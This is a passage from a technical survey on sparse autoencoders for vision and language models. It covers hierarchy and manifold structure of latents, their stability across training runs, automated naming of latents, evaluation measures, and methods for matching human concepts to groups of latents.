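People could browse a large dictionary from broad concepts to narrow ones if its general and specific latents were active together as they should be. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are, using six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal model Gemma 4 E2B.

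Each SAE had about 6,100 latents. For five of the six SAE types, the researchers made one latent the parent of another if it was active in at least 90% of the cases where the other was active, with stronger activity counting for more. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the hierarchy and another 500,000 to evaluate it. The sixth type, H-SAE, has a hierarchy built in, with 361 general latents and 16 more specific ones under each.

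The table shows the results for CLIP. A matching pursuit SAE selects one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution and chooses the next to fit what remains. In the example with wheel and fur, two steps leave a squared error of about 0.19 instead of 0.25. EWG-SAE divides the latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties.

| SAE type | Variance not explained | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or below |
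|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 11.0% | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 10.7% | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 0 |

Matching pursuit had by far the lowest error but produced no hierarchy, probably because each step removes what similar latents would otherwise respond to. Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity produced many latents below the second level. One of its hierarchies placed chickens and angels under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool", presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for different things.

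A large hierarchy isn't necessarily meaningful. Grandien and colleagues also checked whether a parent responds to a wider variety of images than its children. In H-SAE, parents almost never did, and many children represented no recognizable concept. Even the best Matryoshka SAE had about 1,700 latents that largely overlapped with a sibling and may be redundant.

They also identified a milder problem, soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. Every type that produced a hierarchy on CLIP showed this pattern in many groups. The study measured generality by similarity between image representations rather than by human judgement, but this measure gave the expected order for 94% of the parent-child pairs in ImageNet's human-made hierarchy.

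### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

An SAE reconstructs activations from fixed directions, which suits concepts that are either absent or present to some degree. Days of the week are different because they form a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days roughly as a circle, years as a helix and colors as a curved surface, shapes they call manifolds. Moving an activation along the curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, smoothly changed the model's next-word probabilities, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

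A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to span it. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would be active for every day, and their values would give the position on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the circle, as if each day had its own detector. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents with overlapping ranges are active, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

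The researchers first tested top-k SAEs on synthetic data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each input was the sum of points from four shapes in a 128-dimensional space. SAEs with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and the shapes were diluted when many more were active.

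They then trained L1, JumpReLU, top-k, batch top-k and Matryoshka SAEs on Llama activations from 500 million tokens, with up to 65,536 latents. For each concept, they measured how well a limited number of latents could reconstruct its shape. The reconstructions kept improving as they allowed more latents, well beyond the number needed to capture the shapes, so the SAEs diluted them. When the concept was years, most SAEs had some latents that were active for years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

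Naming one such latent describes only part of the concept, so an interpreter has to find the whole group. Comparing dictionary vectors did not identify the groups, because latents for different parts of a curve can point in unrelated directions. It worked better to measure which latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other. However, this comparison covered only three latents each for colors, days and temperature. One of these measures also revealed a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain scientific measurements are.

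### How much the dictionary changes between runs

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. In one example from Fel and colleagues, the second most important latent for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another. The best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the language model GPT-2. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. In the table, stable latents are those that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable latents are those that reappeared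 in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Batch top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 version was the most stable but reconstructed activations least accurately. Earlier studies disagree about whether L1 or top-k is more stable, possibly because their autoencoders had different numbers of dead latents, which never activate. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the main top-k setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

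*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that stability falls as k, the number of active latents, rises. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which latents were stable, scoring 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers could therefore flag latents that may be unstable without training many SAEs.

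Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents were more often about spelling, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Yet together, the unstable latents span a similar region of activation space in every run, so they aren't simply noise. Each run divides that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 independent features reappeared almost every time, while the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Bhalla and colleagues similarly propose that latents for curved concepts are unstable because many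 different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well.

A latent that seems interpretable isn't necessarily reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well.

### Archetypal SAEs and the dispute over their stability

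Fel and colleagues proposed reducing instability by tying the dictionary to the data. In an archetypal SAE, every dictionary vector is a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Using all the activations would take too much computation, so the researchers grouped them into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centers. A relaxed version lets each dictionary vector move a small distance away from its weighted average.

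Stability here is the average cosine similarity between the dictionary vectors of paired latents from two runs. On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.927 and an ordinary top-k SAE scored 0.542, while the two explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% and 89.5%). In the collage test, the relaxed version reached 94% accuracy, compared with 81%.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the stability result is an artifact of initialization. Every archetypal run started with the same cluster centers as its dictionary, whereas the ordinary SAEs started from different random dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on the language model Pythia-160m with random starting points for both. After 50 million tokens, the archetypal constraint had made the runs agree less. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between matched dictionary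 vectors was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones.

They also found that the cosine measure can exaggerate agreement. If all activations share a large average component, vectors that lie near the data will have similar directions whatever else they represent. Among the DINOv2 cluster centers, the average cosine similarity was 0.298 before they subtracted this component and about zero afterwards. *Archetypal SAE* reports standardizing the data, which would have removed the shared component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

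A shared starting point can still be useful to someone who wants the same dictionary every time, but it doesn't show that the data favor that dictionary over another. The criticism doesn't affect the collage result, because that test doesn't compare runs.

Other approaches try to make training runs produce similar dictionaries even when they start differently. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung require the dot product of each latent's encoder vector and dictionary vector to equal 1. On Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different runs more similar than ordinary training did, throughout training. Gerasimov and colleagues collected dictionary vectors from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting SAE had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance,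 but the method requires training several SAEs first.

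## Giving a learned latent a name

The latents of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers can look at its dictionary vector or at the inputs that activate it. Naming thousands of latents by hand is impractical, so most researchers automate the work with CLIP or a language model. Each name is a guess about what the latent represents and needs to be checked.

### Matching dictionary vectors to words

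In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) named latents using only their dictionary vectors. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the output of CLIP's image encoder. Its dictionary vectors therefore lie in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so they can be compared with a word's embedding by cosine similarity. The named latents then serve as the concept layer of a CBM, which is why the method is called DN-CBM.

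CLIP's text encoder first turns each of 20,000 common English words v into a vector T(v). The researchers then compute the cosine similarity between a latent's dictionary vector dᵢ and every word, and the closest word becomes the name:

name(i) = the word v with the highest cos(dᵢ, T(v))

This SAE has no offsets, so when only one latent is active, the reconstruction is a multiple of that latent's dictionary vector. The method therefore finds the word that best matches an imaginary image containing only this concept. It needs no example images, but it doesn't work for other networks or for CLIP's inner layers, because their activations lie in different spaces.

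Some word in the vocabulary always has the highest similarity to a latent, even if none fits. Rao and colleagues found two latents that were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the same two latents got these more specific names. When they instead removed the word for bridges, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively.

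To test the names, Rao and colleagues surveyed 22 people, recruited internally. The survey covered 15 latents, five each from groups with high, intermediate and low similarity between the latent's dictionary vector and its name. It also covered nine of CLIP's own output neurons, named by an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. For each unit, participants saw its name and 12 images, the four that activated it most in each of three datasets. They rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a recognizable concept and whether the name described it.

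The latents had more consistent images than the neurons, and their names were generally more accurate. Latents whose dictionary vectors were less similar to their names had less consistent images, so a low similarity suggests that a latent may not represent any single concept. Some latents had consistent images but inaccurate names. The study was small, and it doesn't show which naming method is better, because the latents and neurons also differed in other ways.

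A second test used SUN Attributes, a dataset of scenes labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used these attributes as the vocabulary, dropped latents that matched none of them well, and combined latents with the same name. For each image, they compared the attributes the latents indicated with the labelled ones using the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If an image has six labelled attributes and the latents indicate five, two of them correctly, the index is 2/9, or about 22%.

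The average was 18.3%. Comparing each image directly with the attribute's text in CLIP, without the SAE, gave 22.0%, so the named latents identified the attributes less accurately than CLIP's own scores did. The researchers had not trained the SAE for this dataset, and the test can't show whether a low score comes from a wrong name or a missing latent.

### Matching activation patterns to CLIP scores

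Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use the activating inputs instead, which makes their method suitable for any vision network. They developed it for neurons, but it applies equally to latents. It has three steps:

1. CLIP encodes a set of unlabelled images and a vocabulary. The dot product of the vectors for image i and word t is the score Pᵢₜ.
2. The network processes the same images, and the researchers record the unit's value for each one.
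3. For every word, they compare the unit's values with CLIP's scores across all the images. The word with the most similar pattern becomes the name.

The similarity function in the third step matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng prefer SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), which did better than cosine cubed at naming output units.

SoftWPMI first converts CLIP's scores for each image into probabilities that add up to 1 over the vocabulary:

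p(t | xᵢ) = exp(10 Pᵢₜ) / Σₛ exp(10 Pᵢₛ)

Each image also gets a weight wᵢ, an assumed probability that it shows the unit's concept. The weight is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others. The score of word t is then

score(t) = Σᵢ log(1 − wᵢ + wᵢ p(t | xᵢ)) − log p(t)

The sum is high if the word fits nearly all of the top 100 images. An image that doesn't fit lowers the score by a limited amount, because the expression inside the logarithm can't fall below 1 − wᵢ. The last term, p(t), measures how well the word fits the top images of an average unit in the same layer. Subtracting its logarithm penalizes words that would suit almost any unit.

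For example, suppose a unit has two top images, both of zebras and both with a weight of 1. For each image, CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.4 and "zebra" 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities across the two images gives 0.16 for "animal" and 0.09 for "zebra", so "animal" has the higher product. But if the corresponding averages for the whole layer are 0.08 and 0.01, the scores are log(0.16/0.08) ≈ 0.7 for "animal" and log(0.09/0.01) ≈ 2.2 for "zebra", so the unit gets the more specific name.

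The method's accuracy depends on the images used. For the output units of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct names are the category names, it was right 95.0% of the time with ImageNet images and 46.2% with the small photographs of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs, but the method found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units. This is possible because CLIP's scores are graded, so an image that doesn't show a dog can still fit a breed slightly better than other images do.

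Hidden neurons have no known correct names, so Oikarinen and Weng asked crowdworkers whether each name described the ten images that most activated the neuron. The names received an average rating of 3.57 out of 5. Random words received 2.61, which suggests the raters were lenient.

CLIP-Dissect has trouble separating a property from the objects and scenes that usually have it, because it uses one value per image and ignores where in the image a neuron responds. It gave the name "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. It also missed a neuron that responded to white backgrounds.

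The names matched images from the top 0.1% of a neuron's activations quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the name.

### Asking a model to describe the examples

A language model can write its own name for a latent instead of choosing one from a fixed list. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called M-CBM, which uses GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images as well as text, to name the latents of SAEs trained on image classifiers.

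For each latent, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly, with the most relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Five of the nonactivating images are random, and the other five closely resemble the activating ones. Suppose a latent responds to red birds with black wings. Random images of cars and houses wouldn't rule out the name "bird", but images of red birds with red wings would show that the black wings matter.

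GPT-4.1 then writes a short description, and has to try again if the description includes the name of any of the classifier's categories. The researchers convert the descriptions to vectors with a text-embedding model and remove near-duplicates by merging descriptions whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.98. Naming each concept takes 10 to 20 seconds and costs about $0.02.

The highlighting can mislead the model. On images of skin lesions, the model gave some latents for moles names about skin tone, probably because the highlighting drew attention to the skin around the mole. De Santis and colleagues treat a name as "only a hypothesis". They have GPT-4.1 label images for each name and train new units on those labels, rather than use the latents directly as a concept layer.

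A short name also leaves out some of what the examples show. De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label bird photographs for 293 human-annotated attributes. The model agreed with the annotations 65.9% of the time when given only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when also given 25 example images. The annotations are noisy, so the difference is more informative than either figure.

Context can help the model that names the latents. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, named latents from LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They showed a larger LLaVA model the five images that most activated each latent, with the inactive regions blacked out. They also supplied the question and answer that accompanied each image, which an earlier method had not done. The larger model could leave a latent unnamed if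 it found no common concept.

The procedure for text is similar. In *Group-SAE* (2024), a language model is given ten passages that activate the latent and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long, and writes an explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports significantly better explanations when the activating passages come from the whole range of activation strengths instead of just the top.

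### Testing whether a name predicts activations

An accurate name should let someone predict which inputs activate the latent. Automated tests give this task to a second language model. In detection, this second model reads a name and several passages and predicts which passages activate the latent. Fuzzing is a similar test for individual tokens.

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the model predicts. For latents from the language model Llama 3.2 1B, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64. Activations predicted from the names were usually real, but the predictions missed about a third of the inputs that activated the latents. The names came from the strongest examples, while the test also included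 weaker ones.

The wrong name can score well on a test that measures only precision or only recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets is active on the dogs and the cat. The table shows scores for four possible names. The last column gives intersection over union, which is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both.

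| Name | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, recall can't distinguish the correct name, "pet", from "animal", which is too general, and precision can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too specific. People who judge whether a name fits by looking only at a unit's top images are measuring recall alone. A name that is too broad could therefore do well in both the DN-CBM survey and the crowdworker ratings of CLIP-Dissect.

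To find measures without this bias, Oikarinen and colleagues took correct names and randomly removed half of the labels marking where each concept was present, which makes the concept too specific. In a second check, they added labels to make it too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tested passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

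Correlation failed when it was computed only on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, a common shortcut in language model research. Random inputs rarely include the cases that would expose an overly broad name. If a latent responds only to pets, a test needs some wild animals to show that "animal" is wrong. Such look-alikes can therefore be as useful for testing names as for writing them.

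### Scoring a latent without using its name

A poor prediction score may mean that the name is wrong, or that the latent responds to several unrelated things and no short name would fit. To distinguish these cases, researchers can measure how similar the latent's activating inputs are to one another.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a monosemanticity score for this purpose. A separate vision model, DINOv2, encodes a large set of images, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the encodings of images n and m. Rescaling the latent's values to lie between 0 and 1 gives aₙ for image n. The score is the average of sₙₘ over all pairs of different images, weighted by aₙaₘ, so pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly count most.

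Suppose a latent has the values 1 and 0.8 for two koala photographs and 0.1 for a photograph of a ruler. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the ruler photograph. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is (0.8 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.2 + 0.08 · 0.2) / 0.98 ≈ 0.77. If the latent responded to the ruler as strongly as to the first koala, the score would fall to about 0.4.

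To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people two sets of 16 top images from different units and asked in which set the images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. The 71 participants answered 1,000 questions, with three answers collected for each. The majority answer matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was only 55.7%, little better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but it rose to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score is therefore a good guide to human judgement only when the difference is large.

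The monosemanticity score doesn't depend on a latent's name, so it can't be used to detect a wrong one. The arch bridge latent would have the same score if it were named "prague". A high score also doesn't show which property shared by the top images the latent represents. If all the top images are close-ups of koalas, the latent might represent koalas, gray fur or close-ups of animals.

The score also depends on which images DINOv2 treats as similar. Rao and colleagues found a latent for "asleep" that responded to sleeping animals of different species. A person can see what those images have in common, but the latent could get a low score if DINOv2 mainly separates them by species.

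Text needs a different measure of similarity. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, in which the task is to pick out the one passage that doesn't activate a latent from a group of passages that otherwise do. This also tests whether the activating passages are consistent with each other, without testing a name for the latent.

### Using CLIP both to name and to grade

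CLIP-Dissect's similarity score for the winning word can be used to grade the latent roughly. Oikarinen and Weng found that neurons with a score above 0.16 had an average human rating of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the others. They chose this threshold using the same ratings, so the gap may be smaller for other neurons.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses this score as a low-compute measure of interpretability for SAEs with 65,536 latents. A low score may mean either that the latent is polysemantic or that the vocabulary lacks the right word. A high score can also be misleading. If striped images score highly for "zebra" in CLIP, CLIP-Dissect will name a stripe latent "zebra", and the same CLIP scores will then count as evidence for that name.

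Grading with a different CLIP model reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it. Kulkarni and colleagues modified an SAE by removing weak latents and adding units for chosen concepts, which they trained on labels from one CLIP model. They graded the result with a larger CLIP model. The average CLIP-Dissect score rose from 0.154 for the original SAE to 0.244 for the modified one, and the added units alone scored 0.323. Some of that improvement may reflect mistakes that the two CLIP models share.

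The monosemanticity score, which uses DINOv2 instead of CLIP, also rose, from 0.517 to 0.556. This suggests that the modified SAE's units really are more consistent, but it doesn't confirm that their names are correct. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the accuracy of CLIP-Dissect.

Lanza and colleagues generated names with one model and tested them with two others, CLIP and ALIGN, which both place images and texts in a shared space. A name passed if it matched its own latent's images better than any other name did. Of their visual names, 45% passed with CLIP and 47% with ALIGN, compared with 15% and 13% for the earlier method.

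Because the graders agree, the improvement is less likely to be a quirk of CLIP. However, the new method produced 602 visual or multimodal names, compared with 1,391 for the earlier one, so each of the new method's names may have had fewer competitors. The graders also used the same images that the larger LLaVA model had used to write the names. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for writing and evaluating names, since a description can fit a few examples well and still fail on new ones.

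Stronger evidence for a name has to come from outside the models that produce it, for example from images that people have labelled or images edited to remove the concept.

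## Finding the latents for a given concept

Researchers often start with a concept and need to find its latents, which is the reverse of naming a latent. They may want to know whether a model represents "striped belly", for example, or to stop an image generator from drawing horses. Looking the concept up in a list of latent names isn't enough, because the latent that best matches it may match another concept even better and be named after that one.

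### Why the two directions can disagree

Suppose a set of photographs includes 10 tigers and 30 cars, and one latent is active on all 40 of them and on nothing else. For a match with precision P and recall R, the F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For "tiger", the latent has a recall of 1 and a precision of 10/40, so its F1 score is 0.40. For "car", the precision is 30/40 and the F1 score is 0.86. If no other latent scores above 0.40 for "tiger", a search for "tiger" returns this latent, but anyone naming it would call it "car".

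Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens using synthetic data, in which each concept was a cluster of points in a plane and some clusters overlapped. For each concept, they selected the latents that matched it best, then named those latents after whichever concept they matched best. When the latents active throughout a concept also covered the whole of another concept, the name was wrong 83% of the time with ReLU SAEs and 80% with top-k SAEs. For concepts that lay inside another concept's region, but where the latents active throughout them covered no other whole concept, the name was wrong 2.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively.

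Mapping in the two directions also gives different results in language models. In the SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, where the concepts were token beginnings such as "s" and "st", only 0.3% of concepts mapped to a latent that mapped back to the same concept.

### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a group of latents as the set of inputs that activate every latent in the group. They distinguish three increasingly strict standards for how well the two sets match.

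A group detects a concept if its set includes every input with the concept, apart from exceptions of zero probability. The set may also include other inputs. For example, a latent that is active on all animals, or even on every input, detects "tiger".

Separation also requires the group's set to exclude every other input in the data. For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, x and y. Robins are at (0, 0), and four other birds are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line, and any line with the robins on its active side has at least one other bird there too. A single latent therefore can't separate the robins, but two latents can:

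z₁ = ReLU(0.5 − x − y)

z₂ = ReLU(0.5 + x + y)

Both equal 0.5 for robins. The first is zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second is zero at (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so only robins activate both.

The general conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A single ReLU latent can separate a concept if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of all the other inputs. A finite group of latents can do so if the concept's hull contains none of the other inputs and no point that those inputs come arbitrarily close to. The robins meet only the second condition.

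For some concepts, no single latent is active on exactly the inputs that have the concept. If those inputs are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and an input without the concept is at (0, 0), every latent that is active on the first two is also active on the third, and adding more latents doesn't change this.

Approximation also depends on points where there are no data. A group approximates a concept to within ε if the points it wrongly includes or excludes have a total probability of at most ε, under a distribution that can cover the whole activation space. The two robin latents can approximate the concept poorly because both are active at (10, −10), far from any robin. They might therefore respond to an unfamiliar input that has nothing to do with robins.

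A finite group of ReLU latents can approximate a concept as closely as desired only if the concept fills a convex region, ignoring differences of zero probability. A disc meets this condition, but a ring generally doesn't, because a convex region that covers the ring also covers the hole. For a smooth, rounded convex region in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues give an error bound that shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of latents. Doubling m cuts the bound by 75% in two dimensions, but by only about 1.4% in 101.

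These conditions determine whether suitable ReLU latents could exist, but training may not find them even if they could. In the synthetic data, one concept was surrounded by others, as in the robin example. For that concept, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.405, and a group of seven reached 0.887. For photographs of tench, a type of fish, using five latents instead of one raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, using three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590.

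Of the 15 image and text concepts, 13 had their best ReLU score with several latents, but 12 had their best score overall with a single top-k latent. Top-k latents compete to activate, so whether one activates on an input depends partly on the others. A good match with one top-k latent therefore doesn't mean that this latent identifies the concept on its own.

Requiring several latents to be active can also isolate a concept that none of them represents alone. In one of the Gemma SAEs, a latent for forms of "add" and a latent for sorting verbs were both active on words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". But only 31% of such overlaps had a simple description that fitted well.

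### Matching a concept to several latents

Klotz and colleagues match latents to human annotations of images. They record only whether each latent is active, ignoring its strength, and compare this with the yes-or-no labels for a concept. In one-to-one matching, they choose the latent with the highest F1 score. This works poorly if feature splitting has divided the concept among several latents, so they also developed a method for choosing a group, called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP):

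1. The target is initially the set of images labeled with the concept.
2. FBMP chooses the latent that best matches the target.
3. It removes the images that activate this latent from the target.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until another latent would no longer improve the group's F1 score on the original labels, or until the group reaches a size limit.

A group of latents counts as active if at least one of its latents is active. Suppose "striped belly" applies to images 1 to 4 of a larger set. Latent A is active on images 1 and 2, B on images 3 to 5, and C on images 1 to 7.

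| Latents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.57 | 1 | 0.73 |
| A or B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |

The best group is A and B, but taking the two latents with the highest F1 scores gives C and A, which together score no better than C alone. FBMP would also fail to find the best group if it used F1 in step 2, because it would choose C first, leaving no images in the target, and then stop at 0.73.

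For this reason, Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing latents with a different score in step 2:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

This score gives precision more weight than recall because a later latent can add images the group has missed but cannot remove images it wrongly includes. A scores 0.83 and C scores 0.63, so FBMP chooses A. The target is then images 3 and 4, which B matches best, and the final F1 score is 0.89.

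FBMP did at least as well as choosing the highest-scoring latents at every group size tested. With groups of up to ten latents from a 2,048-latent Matryoshka SAE, it scored 0.40 on everyday photographs, compared with 0.16 for the simpler method. When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 for the bird attributes, half needed no more than five latents. Their default limit is three because larger groups improve the score only slightly.

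Zhang and colleagues require all the latents in a group to be active, while FBMP requires only one. FBMP's rule suits a concept whose varieties have separate latents, such as different kinds of dog, but not a concept that combines two properties. For example, Klotz and colleagues suggest that "striped belly" might be split between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Under FBMP's rule, that group would also be active for striped wings and plain bellies.

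Some latents will match a concept by luck. If each random latent independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching well, the chance of at least one good match would be 12% with 128 latents and 98% with 4,096. Klotz and colleagues confirmed that untrained SAEs, which have random weights, score higher as dictionary size increases, so they subtract an untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score. The 0.40 and 0.16 above include this correction.

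### Testing matches with edited images

A latent can match a concept's labels without representing the concept. In one case, the best match for "sports ball" was a latent whose most strongly activating images all showed tennis, including one with no visible ball. Removing only the ball from a tennis photograph would show whether such a latent responds to the ball or to the setting.

Klotz and colleagues used the image-editing model Flux2 to build two sets of image pairs for this purpose. In synCUB, each of the 2,933 pairs shows the same bird with one attribute changed, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. In synCOCO, each of the 2,534 pairs shows an everyday scene with and without one type of object. The researchers checked every synCOCO pair by hand. For synCUB, they checked only the pairs that an image classifier had flagged, and a later sample suggested that about 10% of the unflagged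 pairs are faulty.

Their Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched latents respond correctly to these edits. For one pair, a group's response is 1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average response of the groups for the added attributes minus that of the groups for the removed ones.

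Suppose 100 edits replace a bird's solid breast with a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, for an average of 0.55. The "solid" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, for an average of −0.30. The TAPAScore is 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85. The maximum score is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, where edits only remove objects.

TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and the uncorrected matching score also fell clearly. Other measures failed this sanity check. The monosemanticity score changed little on either dataset, and a measure of how well an SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for untrained SAEs than for trained ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the monosemanticity score, because it grades individual latents and Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all of them.

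A high TAPAScore could be misleading if edits disturbed many unrelated latents, so Klotz and colleagues also measured how often groups for unchanged attributes switched on or off. The rate was 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but the synCUB rate means about one in five of these groups changed when a bird's other attributes were edited.

### Why a larger dictionary isn't always better

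Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on CLIP and DINOv2 representations of both datasets. The table shows how the corrected matching score and TAPAScore varied with dictionary size for the bird photographs.

| Vision model | SAE type | Size with the best matching score | TAPAScore as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Top-k | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
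| CLIP | Batch top-k | 512 | Follows the matching score |
| CLIP | Matryoshka | 256 | Follows the matching score |
| CLIP | JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable |
| DINOv2 | Top-k | 2,048 | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls |
| DINOv2 | Batch top-k | 512 | Roughly stable |
| DINOv2 | Matryoshka | 256 | Rises |
| DINOv2 | JumpReLU | 4,096 | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |

The problem shows most clearly in the top-k results for CLIP, where larger dictionaries contained latents that agreed better with the labels but responded worse when the attribute itself changed. On everyday photographs, matching scores for CLIP similarly rose until the dictionaries had about 512 to 1,024 latents and then leveled off, while TAPAScores for most SAE types eventually declined. The decline was mild with DINOv2.

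Across SAE types and sizes, better matching correlated with a higher TAPAScore on the bird images. On everyday scenes, match quality was almost unrelated to TAPAScore for FBMP and negatively correlated with it for one-to-one matching. A good statistical match therefore still needs to be tested with edited images.

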